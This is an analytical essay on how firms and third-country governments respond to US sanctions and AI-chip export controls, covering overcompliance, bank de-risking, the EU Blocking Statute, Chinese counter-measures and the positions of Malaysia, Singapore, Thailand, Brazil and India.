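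The study also finds that, outside the West, Russian firms and their partners weakened the effect of the financial sanctions by using the yuan and other non-Western currencies more. Barter played no significant part. The study's records end in December 2023, the month of the order, so they don't cover its effects. But the order targeted the banks that handled those yuan payments, and the rejections of 2024 suggest that it made this workaround harder to use.

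### Banks that nobody had sanctioned

A bank can lose its connections to other banks without doing anything wrong. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) uses commercial data on which banks hold accounts with which others (their correspondents), by country and currency, to track how these links changed as sanctions grew from 2021. Among sanctioned banks that still listed at least one correspondent, the share with one for dollars fell from 87 to 28 per cent, and the share with one for euros fell from 85 to 22 per cent. They also lost yuan correspondents. Those that could still pay in dollars typically needed about a third more steps between banks to reach their main trading partners.

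Unsanctioned banks in Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia, the four countries where sanctions grew most, also lost Western connections, although they could have taken over this business. Matvos and Neiman measure these losses directly, but the data do not record why a bank closed an account. They infer that correspondents probably left for fear of secondary sanctions, of future sanctions or of the cost of checking clients. Part of the loss may also continue a retreat that began before 2022. The number of active correspondent relationships worldwide fell by about 20 per cent between 2012 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues*.

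Matvos and Neiman find that the unsanctioned banks turned to other currencies, especially the yuan, a shift that remains after accounting for changes in trade with China. In 2021 the dollar or the euro offered the shortest route from Belarusian banks to more than 80 per cent of financial institutions abroad, and the yuan to almost none. By 2025 the dollar and euro together offered the shortest route to less than half, and the yuan to about 20 per cent, more than the dollar alone. Outside the heavily sanctioned countries, the yuan's share rose by only about one percentage point.

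### Pressure at a chokepoint

A threat works fastest at a chokepoint, where most of a trade has to pass through a few firms, if those firms also have far more to lose than the trade is worth to them. The large banks met both conditions. Officials could speak to the banks' chief executives in person, but they could not do the same with the more than 8,000 Turkish firms that started selling to Russia after the invasion.

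The big Chinese banks retreated even though they must have known that Washington would hesitate to cut them off. Deccan Herald explains that doing so could hold up American supplies of electronics and medicines. The most likely reason the banks complied is that they had so little to lose by it that even a remote chance of exclusion was enough to persuade them. No study has tested this against other explanations, such as quiet advice from Beijing.

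The effect fades when other firms can do the same job. Any of China's 4,500 regional banks can move yuan, though clumsily, so the large banks' retreat slowed the trade without ending it. Nvidia holds a similar position in AI chips, as its early break with Megaspeed showed. A buyer that Nvidia refuses has fewer alternatives and must use weaker chips or find someone willing to resell Nvidia's.

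## Why firms drop lawful business

The Western banks that closed accounts in Kyrgyzstan and Belarus gave up clients whom no government had sanctioned. Manufacturers, shippers and cloud companies also turn away customers they could lawfully serve. Firms' uncertainty about the law can explain much of this overcompliance.

### A small deal and a large exposure

In that model, a firm stops a forbidden trade when the expected loss from exclusion, *pL*, plus any other costs, *c*, exceeds the profit, *g*. A lawful trade should carry no risk of exclusion, but a firm is rarely certain that a trade is lawful. Let *d* be the firm's estimate of the chance that the rule covers the trade or that officials will act as if it does. The expected loss from exclusion is then *dpL*, and the firm drops the trade when *dpL* + *c* exceeds *g*.

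Suppose the regional distributor, with US$50 million of exposure, gets an order for water pumps that would earn it US$20,000. Its lawyer is 99 per cent sure that the sale is lawful, so *d* is 1 per cent. The distributor thinks a forbidden sale would lead to exclusion one time in ten. Its expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × US$50 million, or US$50,000, which is more than the order would earn, so it refuses. It would accept only if its doubt fell below 0.4 per cent. The newly founded trader, with US$500,000 at stake, would accept the same order if its doubt were below 40 per cent. The multinational would need to be 99.996 per cent sure, which no lawyer will promise.

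The distributor could pay for a review of the buyer. Suppose the review costs US$18,000 and lowers *d* to 0.1 per cent, which cuts the expected loss to US$5,000. The distributor would still be US$3,000 worse off than if it refused the order. If the order earned US$200,000, the review would be worth paying for, because the distributor would expect to keep US$177,000 with it and US$150,000 without it. The cost of checks therefore affects small customers most. No review can bring *d* to zero, because BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List even if it has broken no rule.

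Parent companies also make their subsidiaries more cautious. A Turkish subsidiary may do little business in dollars, but its head office has to consider the whole group and may find it simplest to set one policy for every country. This fits the Turkish records, in which American-owned affiliates cut sales of permitted goods to Russia at least as sharply as sales of banned ones.

Reputation can matter even when the law is clear. *The Impact of External Pressure on Companies' Responses to Sanctions* (Stępień, Early and colleagues, 2024) describes how the French sports retailer Decathlon at first stayed in Russia, then reversed its decision after protesters stood outside its shops with photographs of Ukrainian victims. Firms also fear that rules will widen. The EU had adopted 13 packages of sanctions on Russia by early 2024, so an exporter with a lawful Russian customer in March 2022 had to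 check with each new package whether the trade was still legal, and could lose whatever it had invested in the relationship.

### European firms in Iran

In May 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and began to restore its secondary sanctions. The European Union stayed in the deal, and trade with Iran remained lawful in Europe. From August the EU Blocking Statute forbade European companies to obey the restored US measures. Many large companies left Iran anyway, including the oil company Total, the shipping line Maersk and the carmakers Daimler and PSA. EU exports to Iran fell from about €11 billion in 2017 to about €4.5 billion in 2019, and imports, mostly oil, fell from about €10 billion to less than €1 billion. Iran's recession would have reduced European sales there in any case, but it does not explain why Europe stopped buying Iranian oil.

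In May 2018 Total published the figures behind its decision. US banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing, American investors held more than 30 per cent of its shares, and it had more than US$10 billion of capital in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on its Iranian gas project. Even if Total expected US$500 million from the project (an invented figure) and counted only its American assets as at risk, it should have left once it put the chance of exclusion above 5 per cent.

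Total was complying with the US threat, which covered investment in Iranian gas. Trade in food and medicine is better evidence of overcompliance because US law exempted it. The International Court of Justice noted in October 2018 that Iranians were finding it hard to import food and medical supplies despite the exemption. Human Rights Watch reported a year later that banks and companies were refusing medical trade for fear of penalties.

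The Swiss and US governments responded with a special payment channel. The US Treasury gave assurances to the bank that handled the payments, and exporters supplied detailed records of their sales. The first payment, in January 2020, was for €2.3 million of cancer and transplant drugs. The channel lowered *d* but raised the cost of paperwork.

Some of the refusals were probably ordinary compliance. In September 2019 the Treasury sanctioned Iran's central bank under counter-terrorism powers, and the usual exemptions for food and medicine did not cover those sanctions. The Treasury restored an exemption only in February 2020. A bank that refused a medicine payment involving the central bank between those dates had good legal grounds.

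The Blocking Statute also makes companies' explanations hard to trust. A European company that said it had left Iran to obey US sanctions would have been admitting a breach of EU law. It could lawfully leave for commercial reasons, so it had a strong incentive to cite them.

### Asking firms what they did

Interviews can reveal motives that don't show up in trade data. For *Corporate Responses to Economic Statecraft*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, Laid (2026) asked ten Estonian firms how they had applied EU sanctions on Russia. These firms were obeying their own law rather than responding to a foreign threat, but they had to make similar judgements. Laid classified each firm by its conduct and gave little weight to how it described itself. Eight had done more than the law required, one had done what it required, and one financial firm had come close to doing too little. Another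 financial firm had stopped all payments to Russia and Belarus, although "such a general prohibition did not directly exist in law".

Legal doubt was greatest in early 2022, when the firms had to act before officials had explained the new rules. It later narrowed to questions such as who ultimately owned a customer, but most firms kept the cautious policies they had adopted at the start. Medium-sized firms tended to withdraw altogether because that was simpler than building a system to monitor risky customers. Four of the six firms outside finance described pressure from banks, which questioned them about transactions or blocked payments, so a lawful sale could still go unpaid.

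One Estonian official warned Laid that some firms may complain about unclear rules to justify continuing to trade with Russia. Overcautious firms could presumably exaggerate their doubts too, to avoid telling a customer that its business is not worth the trouble.

Laid chose the ten firms deliberately, so finding overcompliance at eight of them does not show how common it is in Estonia. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Two of the eight had stopped buying directly from Russia but for a while bought from Central Asia, knowing the goods might be Russian. Laid also judged the laxest financial firm partly by comparison with its cautious competitors, and if most banks refuse all Russian payments, a bank that refuses only the forbidden ones will look careless.

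Stępień and colleagues surveyed 610 companies with 50 to 250 employees in the United States, Germany and Poland in March and April 2023. They measured overcompliance by how strongly managers agreed that their company had voluntarily limited its activities related to Russia or Belarus, and that it had withdrawn before sanctions applied. Six other statements measured pressure from the law, politicians, the public, customers and business partners. Companies that reported more pressure also reported more overcompliance, with a coefficient of 0.79 in the main model, where 1 would be close to a perfect match.

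The link was stronger in Germany and Poland (0.49) than in the United States (0.32), although US enforcement is much tougher. Stępień and colleagues suggest that pressure from the public and business partners mattered more in the two European countries, but they had too few responses to separate the kinds of pressure. Companies that sell to consumers did not differ significantly from those that sell to other businesses, which gives little support to the idea that fear of boycotts drives overcompliance. However, only 98 companies sold solely to consumers.

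A more serious problem is that companies reporting overcompliance also tended to report continuing to trade with Russia or trying to get round the sanctions (a correlation of 0.76). Some companies may do both, by dropping one line of business and disguising another. Some managers may also simply have agreed with most of the statements put to them. If so, part of the link between pressure and overcompliance is an artefact of the questionnaire.

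### Overcompliance or ordinary caution

A firm can give up lawful business for reasons unrelated to the law. An American-owned affiliate in Turkey may have stopped selling permitted goods to Russia because its sales office there could not stay open selling only those goods. A manager may also pull a firm out of a country at war because customers there might not pay. A researcher needs to know what the firm would have done if it had been sure the rule did not apply before calling its decision overcompliance.

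Comparing banned goods with permitted goods, as the trade studies did, cannot rule out that firms stopped selling permitted goods because a sales office closed. Asking managers about their motives helps, but they may not tell the truth or may have had several reasons. The best evidence would come from what happens after a government confirms that the trade is lawful. If trade resumes, legal doubt was probably holding it back, and if it doesn't, the reason was probably commercial. The Swiss channel is one small example. BIS may provide a better one if it grants licences to data centres whose lenders are now waiting, because those lenders will then have to decide on commercial grounds alone.

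### Huawei's chips in Malaysia

In AI, a firm may be unsure whether it can lawfully use a particular chip. On 13 May 2025 BIS announced in a press release that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. Within days it replaced this with a warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models.

In its detailed guidance, BIS presumed that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips had needed a US licence that nobody had obtained, according to Crowell's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to deal in goods involved in a violation. If the presumption is right, a company anywhere in the world that buys, finances, repairs or uses one of these chips also breaks US law. A company can try to rebut the presumption, though Crowell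 expects this to be difficult. The same presumption may cover other Chinese chips above the performance threshold, and BIS called its list of Huawei models illustrative.

The new wording therefore changed the tone of the announcement but left the legal risk much the same. Slight doubt would be enough for a data centre owner in Kuala Lumpur that depends on Nvidia to avoid Ascend chips, and the owner might also avoid weaker Chinese chips that the guidance does not cover. Beijing made avoiding Chinese chips riskier by warning on 21 May that anyone who helped enforce the US measure could be breaking Chinese law.

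On 19 May Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, announced that a national AI project would run on Ascend chips, with 3,000 in place by 2026. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, publicly cited the announcement as proof that Chinese AI hardware was spreading. The next day Teo's office withdrew the remarks without explanation. Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia, and the trade ministry described the project as a private venture that the government had neither developed nor endorsed.

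Many people saw this as Malaysia retreating under American pressure, which is plausible given the timing, but the episode is weak evidence of overcompliance. Nobody has shown that the chips were on order, so there may have been no deal to drop. If BIS's presumption was correct, using the chips would have broken US law, and giving them up would have been simply complying with it.

### Chipmakers and cloud companies

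A company may also look overcautious when it is obeying an order that outsiders cannot see. In November 2024 the Financial Times reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most of the world's advanced chips, had told Chinese designers that it would stop making their most advanced AI chips. No published rule required such a broad refusal. Reuters then reported that the US Commerce Department had sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop. BIS can use such a letter to impose an unpublished licence requirement on a single company.

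It is also unclear whether officials asked for the limit that Nvidia reportedly set on its cloud partners' Chinese business. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relays a Financial Times report based on five people familiar with the matter. Nvidia had told cloud providers that under new contracts they must sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Its sales staff gave the instruction verbally, about two weeks before BIS issued the November rule. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the limit as a revenue threshold and reports that foreign cloud providers are scrambling to respond.

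Nvidia's limit and the BIS rule restrict different companies. Suppose a small operator has 1,000 H100 chips and rents 600 to a Chinese AI company, for a TPP of about 9.5 million. That is under the 12,000,000 threshold in section 744.24, so the operator needs no licence for that customer. But it exceeds Nvidia's limit because about 60 per cent of its business is Chinese, and it would have to drop lawful business to keep its supplier. A larger operator that rents 4,000 of its 10,000 chips to the same customer is within Nvidia's limit but needs a licence, because the TPP is about 63 million.

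After BIS issued the rule, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Nvidia also had reasons beyond the rule to be cautious. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after revelations of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. The resignation heightened concern that China could rent Nvidia's chips through South-east Asia. In those weeks, another story about China would probably have hurt the company more than losing a few cloud customers.

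### What the lenders are doing

Some lenders are using loan contracts to protect themselves against export-control violations. Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, reports that Citigroup and JPMorgan added terms on US chip exports to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, which is owned by the investment firm Bain Capital and formerly supplied Megaspeed. Faisal, relaying Bloomberg, puts the loan at US$6.6 billion and says the clause makes the borrower responsible for complying with the export controls and could let the lenders declare a default. With that much debt at stake, Bridge would have good reason to refuse a Chinese tenant even if the tenant's computing fell below the licensing threshold, in case BIS later counted it differently.

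One bank turned down a US$372 million loan for Digital Halo, whose Malaysian data centre serves Alibaba and other customers. Bloomberg counted four delayed loans totalling US$7.8 billion, including those for Aolani and GMI Cloud, and had reported no cancellations by 25 November. More than a dozen bankers said the uncertainty alone would delay deals. Analysts at the rating agency S&P thought lenders would probably stay cautious even if Washington reversed the rule immediately, because lenders had seen how far US policy could reach.

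Not all of these delays are overcompliance. El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026) attributes the pause to the risk that the curbs will hurt the banks' clients, which is a reasonable concern for a lender. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of US$12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. That total may include projects that legally need a licence as well as those that don't.

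Counting cancelled plans can also overstate the loss. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-east Asia "may not happen". The former manager said operators sometimes reserve far more electricity than they need, to lock in the price, because the expected profit can outweigh the penalty for not using it. Some of the signed capacity might therefore never have opened, whatever the rules were.

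### Caution that regulators want

A seller that turns away lawful customers may be acting sensibly, because it cannot easily tell them from fronts for forbidden buyers. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. Stan reports that US prosecutors this year charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about US$2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to China.

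Sellers that follow BIS guidance may refuse customers they could lawfully supply. The May 2025 guidance, which Crowell reproduces, lists warning signs such as a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, has almost no online presence, or cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. Under the guidance, sellers should check when each new customer was founded and, as good practice, visit the data centre or hire an auditor. Crowell warns that BIS could treat a failure to update company policies as an aggravating factor in a later case.

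Some honest customers show the same warning signs as fronts. Many companies, for example, had no reason to buy AI chips before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they have no history of buying them. Suppose 2 of every 100 new customers are fronts, and the warning signs pick out 80 per cent of the fronts and 20 per cent of the honest customers (all invented figures). The seller would flag about 21 customers, of whom fewer than 2 would be fronts. If it refused them all, it would turn away nearly 20 honest buyers. That may still be worthwhile for a seller whose whole business depends on its standing with BIS.

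Losing some lawful sales may be worthwhile for BIS too, if a single diverted cluster could train a dangerous model or help a foreign military. A vague rule also makes sellers hold back more than BIS staff could enforce case by case. But a start-up in Kuala Lumpur that never gets its servers bears that loss itself. BIS also wants American technology adopted worldwide "for legitimate commercial purposes", according to a statement quoted in an Al Jazeera report, *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026). Refusals by cautious sellers work against that aim, and they will not show up in BIS's licensing figures if the customer gives up before anyone applies for a licence.

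## How governments in third countries respond

Unlike a firm, a government can respond to Washington's threats against its industries by forbidding its companies to comply, requiring them to comply, or bargaining over which demands to accept.

### Europe's order to refuse

The EU passed its Blocking Statute in November 1996 in response to the US Helms-Burton Act, which let Americans sue foreign companies that used property confiscated by Cuba. The statute forbids compliance with the US laws it lists and, as CSIS notes, cancels the effect in Europe of foreign court judgments based on them. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously damage it.

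The EU's blocking statute was most useful in its first years, when the EU used it as a bargaining tool alongside a complaint at the World Trade Organization. In May 1998 the Clinton administration waived sanctions on Total over an Iranian gas investment, and successive presidents suspended lawsuits under the Helms-Burton Act until Donald Trump allowed them in 2019. The trade complaint may have contributed as much as the statute to the waiver and the suspensions.

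The law had much less effect on companies. In November 2018 Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary ended its phone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, even though the bank had paid its bills. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2021 that a company may end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company is obeying US sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. The court also told national judges to consider whether defying the sanctions would cost the company disproportionately. This gives the companies most exposed to US penalties the best defence.

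The penalties are also small. Germany's maximum fine for a breach is €500,000, while Deutsche Telekom earned more than €35 billion a year in the United States. Counting only one year of that revenue, the expected loss from exclusion from the US market exceeds the fine unless the chance of exclusion is below about 0.001 per cent.

France, Germany and Britain also tried to give companies a way to be paid for trade with Iran. In January 2019 they set up INSTEX, a company that would match European exports to Iran with imports from it. If a French company sold €1 million of medicine to Iran and a German company bought €1 million of Iranian pistachios, the German buyer would pay the French seller. A sister company in Iran would arrange for the Iranian medicine buyer to pay the pistachio seller. No payment would cross Iran's border or involve dollars.

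INSTEX could cover exports to Iran only up to the value of what Europe bought from Iran, which was little once Europe stopped buying Iranian oil. It also didn't protect exporters from the Treasury, which could still punish them for the sale. INSTEX completed its first transaction in March 2020 and, according to CSIS, processed only a few more before it wound down in 2023.

The United States has reopened the original dispute over Cuba. An order of 1 May 2026 copies the design of the main Russia order, including its threat to foreign banks. CSIS counts 55 listings under the new order, including a Canadian-Cuban nickel and cobalt venture. Fewer than 1 per cent of US listings on Cuba also appear on EU or British lists, so Washington has almost no allied support.

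European companies could again face contradictory orders from Washington and Brussels. The Blocking Statute covers only the US measures named in its annex, so the EU would have to add the new order, as it added the Iran measures in 2018. But CSIS expects most companies to find Cuba too small to be worth the risk. Suppliers in the euro area sold Cuba an average of US$463 million of sensitive goods a year from 2021 to 2025, more than China did but very little compared with their dollar business.

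### China's orders to third-country firms

China has similar laws and can do much more harm to a company that ignores them. Commerce ministry rules of January 2021 require Chinese companies to report foreign measures that stop them trading with third countries, and let the ministry forbid compliance. The ministry first used that power in May 2026, over US sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. The broader Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 forbids any organisation or individual to help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies, and lets those companies sue for damages in Chinese courts.

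A European bank that complies with US demands risks a fine at home. A foreign company that complies at China's expense can lose Chinese customers or supplies, a threat of exclusion like those the United States makes. In October 2025 China banned dealings with five US subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, for assisting a US investigation of Chinese shipping. That month it also put TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see who made them, on its unreliable entity list.

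China also announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule that October. Goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Advanced chips and AI research with military uses would face closer review. China suspended the rule until 10 November 2026 under its trade truce with Washington.

Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, came under pressure from both the US and China. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the US Entity List, and the affiliates rule that BIS published in late September 2025 extended the listing to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government gave itself the power to block the company's management decisions. It cited poor governance, but court papers showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that the Chinese chief executive would probably have to be replaced if Nexperia wanted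 an exemption. On 4 October Beijing stopped exports from Nexperia's factory in China, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers began to run short. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

A Malaysian data centre operator could face the same conflict if it turned away a Chinese tenant to satisfy BIS. If it has no assets in China, a Chinese court judgment would be hard to enforce, but Beijing could still discourage other tenants or hold up electrical equipment. Beijing doesn't seem to have pressed Malaysia yet. The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said, in an interview before he met Xi Jinping in November, that China had raised no concerns about Malaysia's technology arrangements with Washington.

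### Giving up Chinese business for access

The clearest case of a third country siding with the United States over AI involves G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group chaired by the Emirati national security adviser. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By early 2024 its investment arm had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. That April Microsoft invested US$1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement backed by the US and Emirati governments.

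The chips took longer, as the Commerce Department did not authorise G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips until November 2025. G42 had given up its Chinese suppliers almost two years before it received this main reward, a risk that a company with less patient owners might not have taken.

The Emirates did not give up Chinese or Russian business in general, and Timofeev's count of US listings over Russia includes many companies there. The government could settle G42's policy in a few meetings, whereas Dubai has thousands of traders, each with its own reasons to carry on. The Emirates also stood to gain a national AI industry from changing G42's policy, and had nothing comparable to gain from restraining the traders.

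The Netherlands and Japan made a similar choice over the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and it had never received a licence to sell them to China. After the US controls of October 2022, Washington asked both countries to restrict other tools as well. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced of ASML's older machines that September, though neither country named China in its rules.

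Washington could have claimed authority over many of these tools because they contain American parts. When BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and some thirty other countries. The Dutch and Japanese kept control of licensing decisions by writing their own rules.

Even so, US controls initially helped toolmakers in third countries. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, matched US measures against China with monthly trade data for the same products from other countries in the chip supply chain. US chip exports fell, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose by a statistically significant amount. The economists take this as a sign that Washington had limited power to enforce its policy through other governments.

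That conclusion needs some care, because the study measures short-term effects. Chinese factories had good reason to buy before the Dutch and Japanese rules arrived, so part of the rise may be stockpiling. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 49 per cent in the first half of 2024, partly because ASML was delivering old orders. The Singapore figure may also include American companies, since Applied Materials and others build equipment there. If so, some of the trade that Washington stopped at home continued from American companies' foreign factories.

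### Malaysia's partial compliance

Malaysia has tried to satisfy Washington on smuggling while keeping its Chinese customers. On 14 July 2025 it began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips. Baker Botts' *U.S. AI Chip Policy* explains that the government used the catch-all clause of its Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which covers goods not on its control list. Washington was then drafting chip controls for Malaysia and Thailand, and the requirement was probably meant in part to prevent them.

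The permit applies only when a chip leaves the country. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their end users. Industry sources told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysia had therefore tightened controls on chip diversion but not on the rental business, which was worth far more to it.

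In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States. In return for lower tariffs, it agreed to align with US export controls and to stop its companies from replacing the supplies those controls cut off. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs, which removed much of what Malaysia had gained from the agreement and made the agreement's status uncertain.

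Malaysia's position shifted quickly in November 2026. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation because nobody had supplied credible evidence or made a formal request. Three days later his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. By 18 November, two days after the US rule came out, Malaysia was investigating the subsidiary, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johari also said that data centres should comply with the US rules and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements. The advice to cut off the seven blacklisted firms followed within a week.

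Anwar's public statements were more defiant. In the interview published on 24 November he accepted that Washington could set conditions for American companies, but said this would not stop Malaysia working with Chinese ones. He also said that foreign investors who wanted government help to protect their supply chains would have to pay for it.

On 1 December he gave parliament a more exact version, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips that American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States, but it would reject any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said he had told Trump this at an Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) summit in Manila.

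This line does not settle the dispute over data centres. Anwar was talking about chips made in Malaysia, and he divided companies by the nationality of the investor. The November rule mostly concerns Taiwanese-made chips that data centres import, and it depends on the nationality of the customer. Anwar's distinction does not cover a Malaysian operator with a Chinese tenant, the kind of company the rule affects most. He may have left this vague on purpose, so that he could claim to have defended Chinese investment without telling any operator to defy BIS.

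Malaysia has good reason to avoid clearly choosing between the United States and China. Mustaffa reports that approved investment in the first nine months of 2026 was about 60 billion ringgit from the United States and about 38 billion from China. Malaysian companies are also exposed. YTL Power, whose data centre business is an Nvidia partner, lost 5.5 billion ringgit, an eighth of its market value, in the week of 10 November as investors tried to work out how much of its business came from Megaspeed.

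On 6 December Anwar said that Malaysia was still negotiating and that he had sent two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the effect on jobs (The Straits Times, *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions*, 2026). He had also discussed the problem with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, hoped to raise it with Indonesia's president, and wanted a common ASEAN position.

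A common position would help most against the licence requirement for all buyers in the listed countries. An investor whose customers are not Chinese can avoid that requirement by building in the Philippines, so each listed country has reason to seek its own exemption before its neighbours do. The separate requirement for large Chinese tenants applies in every country, so the four ASEAN members on the list have less reason to worry about losing investment to one another over it.

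### Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Singapore has cooperated with the United States within its own law. Its government told parliament in February 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but would act against companies that used deception to get round them. That month, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers would end up. The alleged offence was lying to suppliers, so Singapore could help Washington without accepting that US export law applied on its territory.

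Singapore has also complained about the help it gets in return, saying on 12 November 2026 that it had received "limited information or assistance" from the Americans in its 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies, according to Teoh. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*, an opinion article by Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, argues that Singapore is in a stronger position than its neighbours because it already has strict export controls and a mature data centre industry.

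Thai officials mostly tried to calm investors. Reuters' *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the central bank expected limited effects if Thai businesses could meet the US requirements. The commerce ministry pointed out that the rule was not a ban and that the United States supplied only 0.7 per cent of Thailand's chip imports, according to the Thai business site bangkokbiznews (2026). That share is a poor measure of Thailand's exposure, because most BIS-controlled chips reach the country from Taiwan or inside servers assembled elsewhere.

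The Board of Investment argued more convincingly that Thailand's main digital investors were American companies, which can use the exemption for US-owned firms (bangkokbiznews, *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ*, 2026). The finance ministry even saw a benefit in the rule, which it thought might delay chips but would help put Thai data centres in order, according to the news site Posttoday (2026). The ministry had a reason to want that. Eco-Business reports that in May US authorities had publicly linked a Bangkok company with a role in the national AI programme to the alleged diversion of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to China.

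Thailand's own operators have more reason to worry. *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (The Nation Thailand, 2026) cites a Thai industry source who said operators would have to pay for customer checks and might run their machines below capacity, while corporate customers moved to Amazon, Microsoft and Google to be sure of getting new chips. The source thought Chinese cloud companies in Thailand might switch to Chinese hardware. If both shifts happened, Thailand would keep its data centres but lose much of its domestic cloud industry.

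Indonesia agreed to cooperate with Washington on export controls in a July 2025 joint statement on tariffs. It also has a chip-rental business to protect. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a Shanghai AI company to use remotely.

Brazil is an unusual entry on the list, and BIS gave no specific reason for including it. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the most likely explanation is a data centre for ByteDance, under construction at the port of Pecém in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, points out that the US rule targets the kind of computing that Brazil hopes to sell abroad. Much may depend on what ByteDance does at the site, because the exemption for recommender systems could cover a data centre that only selects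 videos for TikTok.

The Brazilian government also has its own purchases at stake. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, lists a planned federal supercomputer and the private data centres that a tax scheme called Redata is meant to attract. A 2025 law allows Brazil to retaliate against other countries' trade measures, but it would have to target American goods other than chips because it has no other source of equivalent chips.

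### India and Russian oil

India is a useful comparison because the United States threatened the country as a whole. Russia supplied about 2 per cent of India's crude oil before 2022 and more than a third by 2024. In August 2025 Trump added a 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods because of these purchases, raising the total on many of them to 50 per cent. India's government estimated that the higher duties affected about US$48 billion of exports.

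India's government called the tariff unjustified and its refiners kept buying Russian oil, although on a simple calculation India should have given in. The refiners were then saving roughly US$2 a barrel, or about US$1.2 billion a year on 1.7 million barrels a day. Indian officials argued that world oil prices would jump if India stopped buying, and that Europe and the United States still traded with Russia themselves. Giving way in public would also have hurt the prime minister politically at home and invited further demands.

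India's purchases of Russian oil fell after Washington threatened companies instead. In October 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, and Reliance, India's largest private refiner, stopped taking Russian crude at its export refinery from 20 November. India's imports of Russian oil fell from about 1.8 million barrels a day in November to about 1.2 million in December. The sanctions do not account for the whole fall, because refiners had stocked up in November and a coming EU ban on fuel made from Russian crude also gave Reliance a reason to stop.

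Trump lifted the extra tariff in February 2026 and stated in his order that India had committed to stop importing Russian oil. The Indian government said only that it bought oil based on price and national interest. A month later, with Gulf supplies disrupted, the US Treasury licensed Indian purchases of Russian oil already at sea.

In 2025 India's trade directorate told exporters of sensitive technology, including AI chips, to set up compliance programmes with risk assessments and staff training, according to Baker Botts. India evidently accepted American demands on AI chips in the same year that it refused a different American demand.

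### What predicts a government's response

In December 2026 bangkokbiznews reported that the Thailand Development Research Institute, a think tank, sorts the risk to Thai data centre projects by their reliance on US technology and their closeness to Chinese companies. Sorting by dependence works for projects, but India is a clear exception among governments, and the table suggests that other factors also matter.

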